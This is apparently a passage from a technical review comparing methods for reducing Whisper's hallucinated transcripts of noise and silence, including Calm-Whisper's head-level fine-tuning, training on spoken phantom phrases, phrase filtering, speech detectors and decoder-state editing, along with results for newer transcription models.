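In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of the decoder that causes phantom text, rather than filtering transcripts. Each of the 32 layers in Whisper large-v3's decoder has 20 attention heads, small components that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction. They switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time, and ran the model on UrbanSound8K, 8,732 short clips of city sounds.

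Switching off head 1 reduced phantom text the most, followed by heads 11 and 6. With all three off, the share of clips that produced any text fell from 99.97% to 24.10%, but the model also made more errors on speech. Switching off head 0 as well made both results worse, so the heads do not act independently.

Wang and colleagues then switched the heads back on and fine-tuned only those three in each layer. They trained on 105 hours of noise and music, with an empty transcript as the target for every clip. For comparison, they also trained the whole decoder. The speech tests used two sets of English audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech.

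| Version of Whisper | Noise clips with any text | Word errors, clear speech | Word errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads trained, 3 passes | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Three heads trained, 5 passes | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder trained, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Five passes removed over 80% of the phantom text and raised the word error rate by less than 0.1 points. Much of the original phantom text was trivial, as 55.2% of the clips had produced only "so". But outputs longer than five tokens, which are more likely to mislead a reader, also fell from 742 to 91. Training the whole decoder almost eliminated phantom text but made the model useless, with a word error rate of 100%, the same as a recogniser that always returns an empty transcript.

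The result for five passes may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the number of passes using the same noise clips and one of the speech sets on which they report results.

### When a quieter model misses real speech

Training a speech recognition model to output nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested whether training on spoken examples of phantom phrases would prevent this. Zolkepli merged public lists of these phrases in 100 languages and used speech synthesis to make 22,845 training clips of the phrases being spoken.

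Each experiment fine-tuned two copies of Whisper large-v3 with the same settings. Both were trained on noise with empty transcripts and on some ordinary speech, but only one was also trained on the spoken phrases. In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the phrases reduced phantom text on real recordings without voices, and in 32 it helped the model recognise the phrases when someone did say them.

The table shows the pair that includes the model Zolkepli considers best. The last column gives the average character error rate across 58 languages. This rate counts errors in letters rather than words because some languages do not put spaces between words.

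| Version of Whisper | Voice-free clips with words | Spoken phrases recognised | Word errors, English | Character errors, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Trained without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Trained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

This is one of the two pairs in which the model trained without spoken phrases produced fewer phantom words, but it also missed nearly half of the actual phrases. The model trained with spoken phrases reduced phantom words from 61.9% to 2.4% on 42 clips of near-silence. Some of its improvement in recognising phrases may come from getting used to synthetic voices, since the test phrases were synthetic too. This model also became worse at other languages.

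Zolkepli did not test Calm-Whisper, whose narrower training may do less damage. But Wang and colleagues checked it only on English audiobooks, which can miss this kind of damage. In 30 of Zolkepli's pairs, both models kept their English word error rate at or below 4.0%. The models trained without spoken phrases still recognised only 54% to 60% of the phrases, and their errors in other languages rose sharply.

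The same experiment is relevant to data curation. Several companies train new speech models on transcripts written by Whisper, after filtering out the phantom sentences. Zolkepli argues that this filtering also removes the examples a model needs to learn that it should sometimes output nothing. Developers could preserve these examples by keeping the audio and replacing its transcript with an empty one. The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test models trained on filtered transcripts. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which one such model, Distil-Whisper, hallucinated less than Whisper on long recordings.

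### What each remedy misses and costs

Filtering with the phrase list takes little compute and needs no access to the model, but it can delete words that someone actually said. For example, it would delete "thanks for watching" when a video presenter signs off with it. Barański and colleagues left "thank you" and other everyday expressions off the list for this reason, although "thank you" was the most common phantom output. These omitted expressions made up at least 39% of the outputs, and another 33% appeared only once and so did not qualify. The list therefore contains at most 28% of the outputs as complete phrases, though the filter also catches listed phrases inside longer text.

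A longer list catches more phantom sentences but is more likely to remove real speech. On clips without speech, 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched one of the 40,891 phrases Zolkepli had collected. On clips with speech from the same collection, roughly 18% to 22% of outputs matched. Some of those were probably phantom sentences too, but a filter can't identify them from the text alone. Barański and colleagues suggest checking whether the sounds of a suspect phrase line up with the audio, which takes more computing.

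A speech detector avoids this problem because it classifies the sound rather than the words, but it fails when noise resembles speech. Wang and colleagues report that the detector Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips in one collection of environmental sounds. A detector can also cut out quiet speech, and it adds another model to run on every recording.

Calm-Whisper adds no computation at run time. It also helps in programs such as vLLM, which lacks several of Whisper's safeguards, including the no-speech threshold. But someone has to find the responsible heads again for each new model. Calm-Whisper also still produced text for 15.51% of the noise clips, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on long pauses within real speech, where Koenecke and colleagues found the harmful examples.

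The studies' results cannot simply be ranked, because the researchers counted phantom text differently. Wang and colleagues counted any output, while Barański and colleagues ignored outputs containing only punctuation or symbols. On Zolkepli's near-silent clips, ignoring those outputs lowers the original Whisper's rate of phantom text from 100% to 61.9%.

Another option is to edit the decoder's internal states as it runs. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) compared noise clips that produced text with those that did not, and found the directions in which the decoder's internal states differed most. Their software removes those directions when Whisper's own estimate suggests there may be no speech, then transcribes the clip again. On UrbanSound8K, this reduced phantom text in large-v3 from 76.08% to 2.74%.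 Across three sizes of Whisper, it also wrongly rejected 0.41% to 9.97% of real speech clips. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest sending uncertain clips to a person instead of discarding them.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) steered the encoder instead and reduced Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%.

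### Newer speech models

Newer recognisers still produce text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of noise files and FunASR for 29.3%, compared with 4.5% for a model trained to recognise when the signal was uncertain.

The stock sentences have not disappeared either. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which several models were asked what the speaker said in a recording of white noise. MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!" One recording cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the fault is not confined to Whisper.

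OpenAI's newer models appear to hallucinate less. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that a transcription model released that December produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with noise and silence. The announcement omits the underlying rates and the change in training that produced the improvement.

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Transcribe, which lets developers supply product names and other keywords that speakers may use. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells developers to check that these keywords do not appear in the transcript when nobody said them. It also advises developers who need ready-made subtitle files to keep using Whisper.
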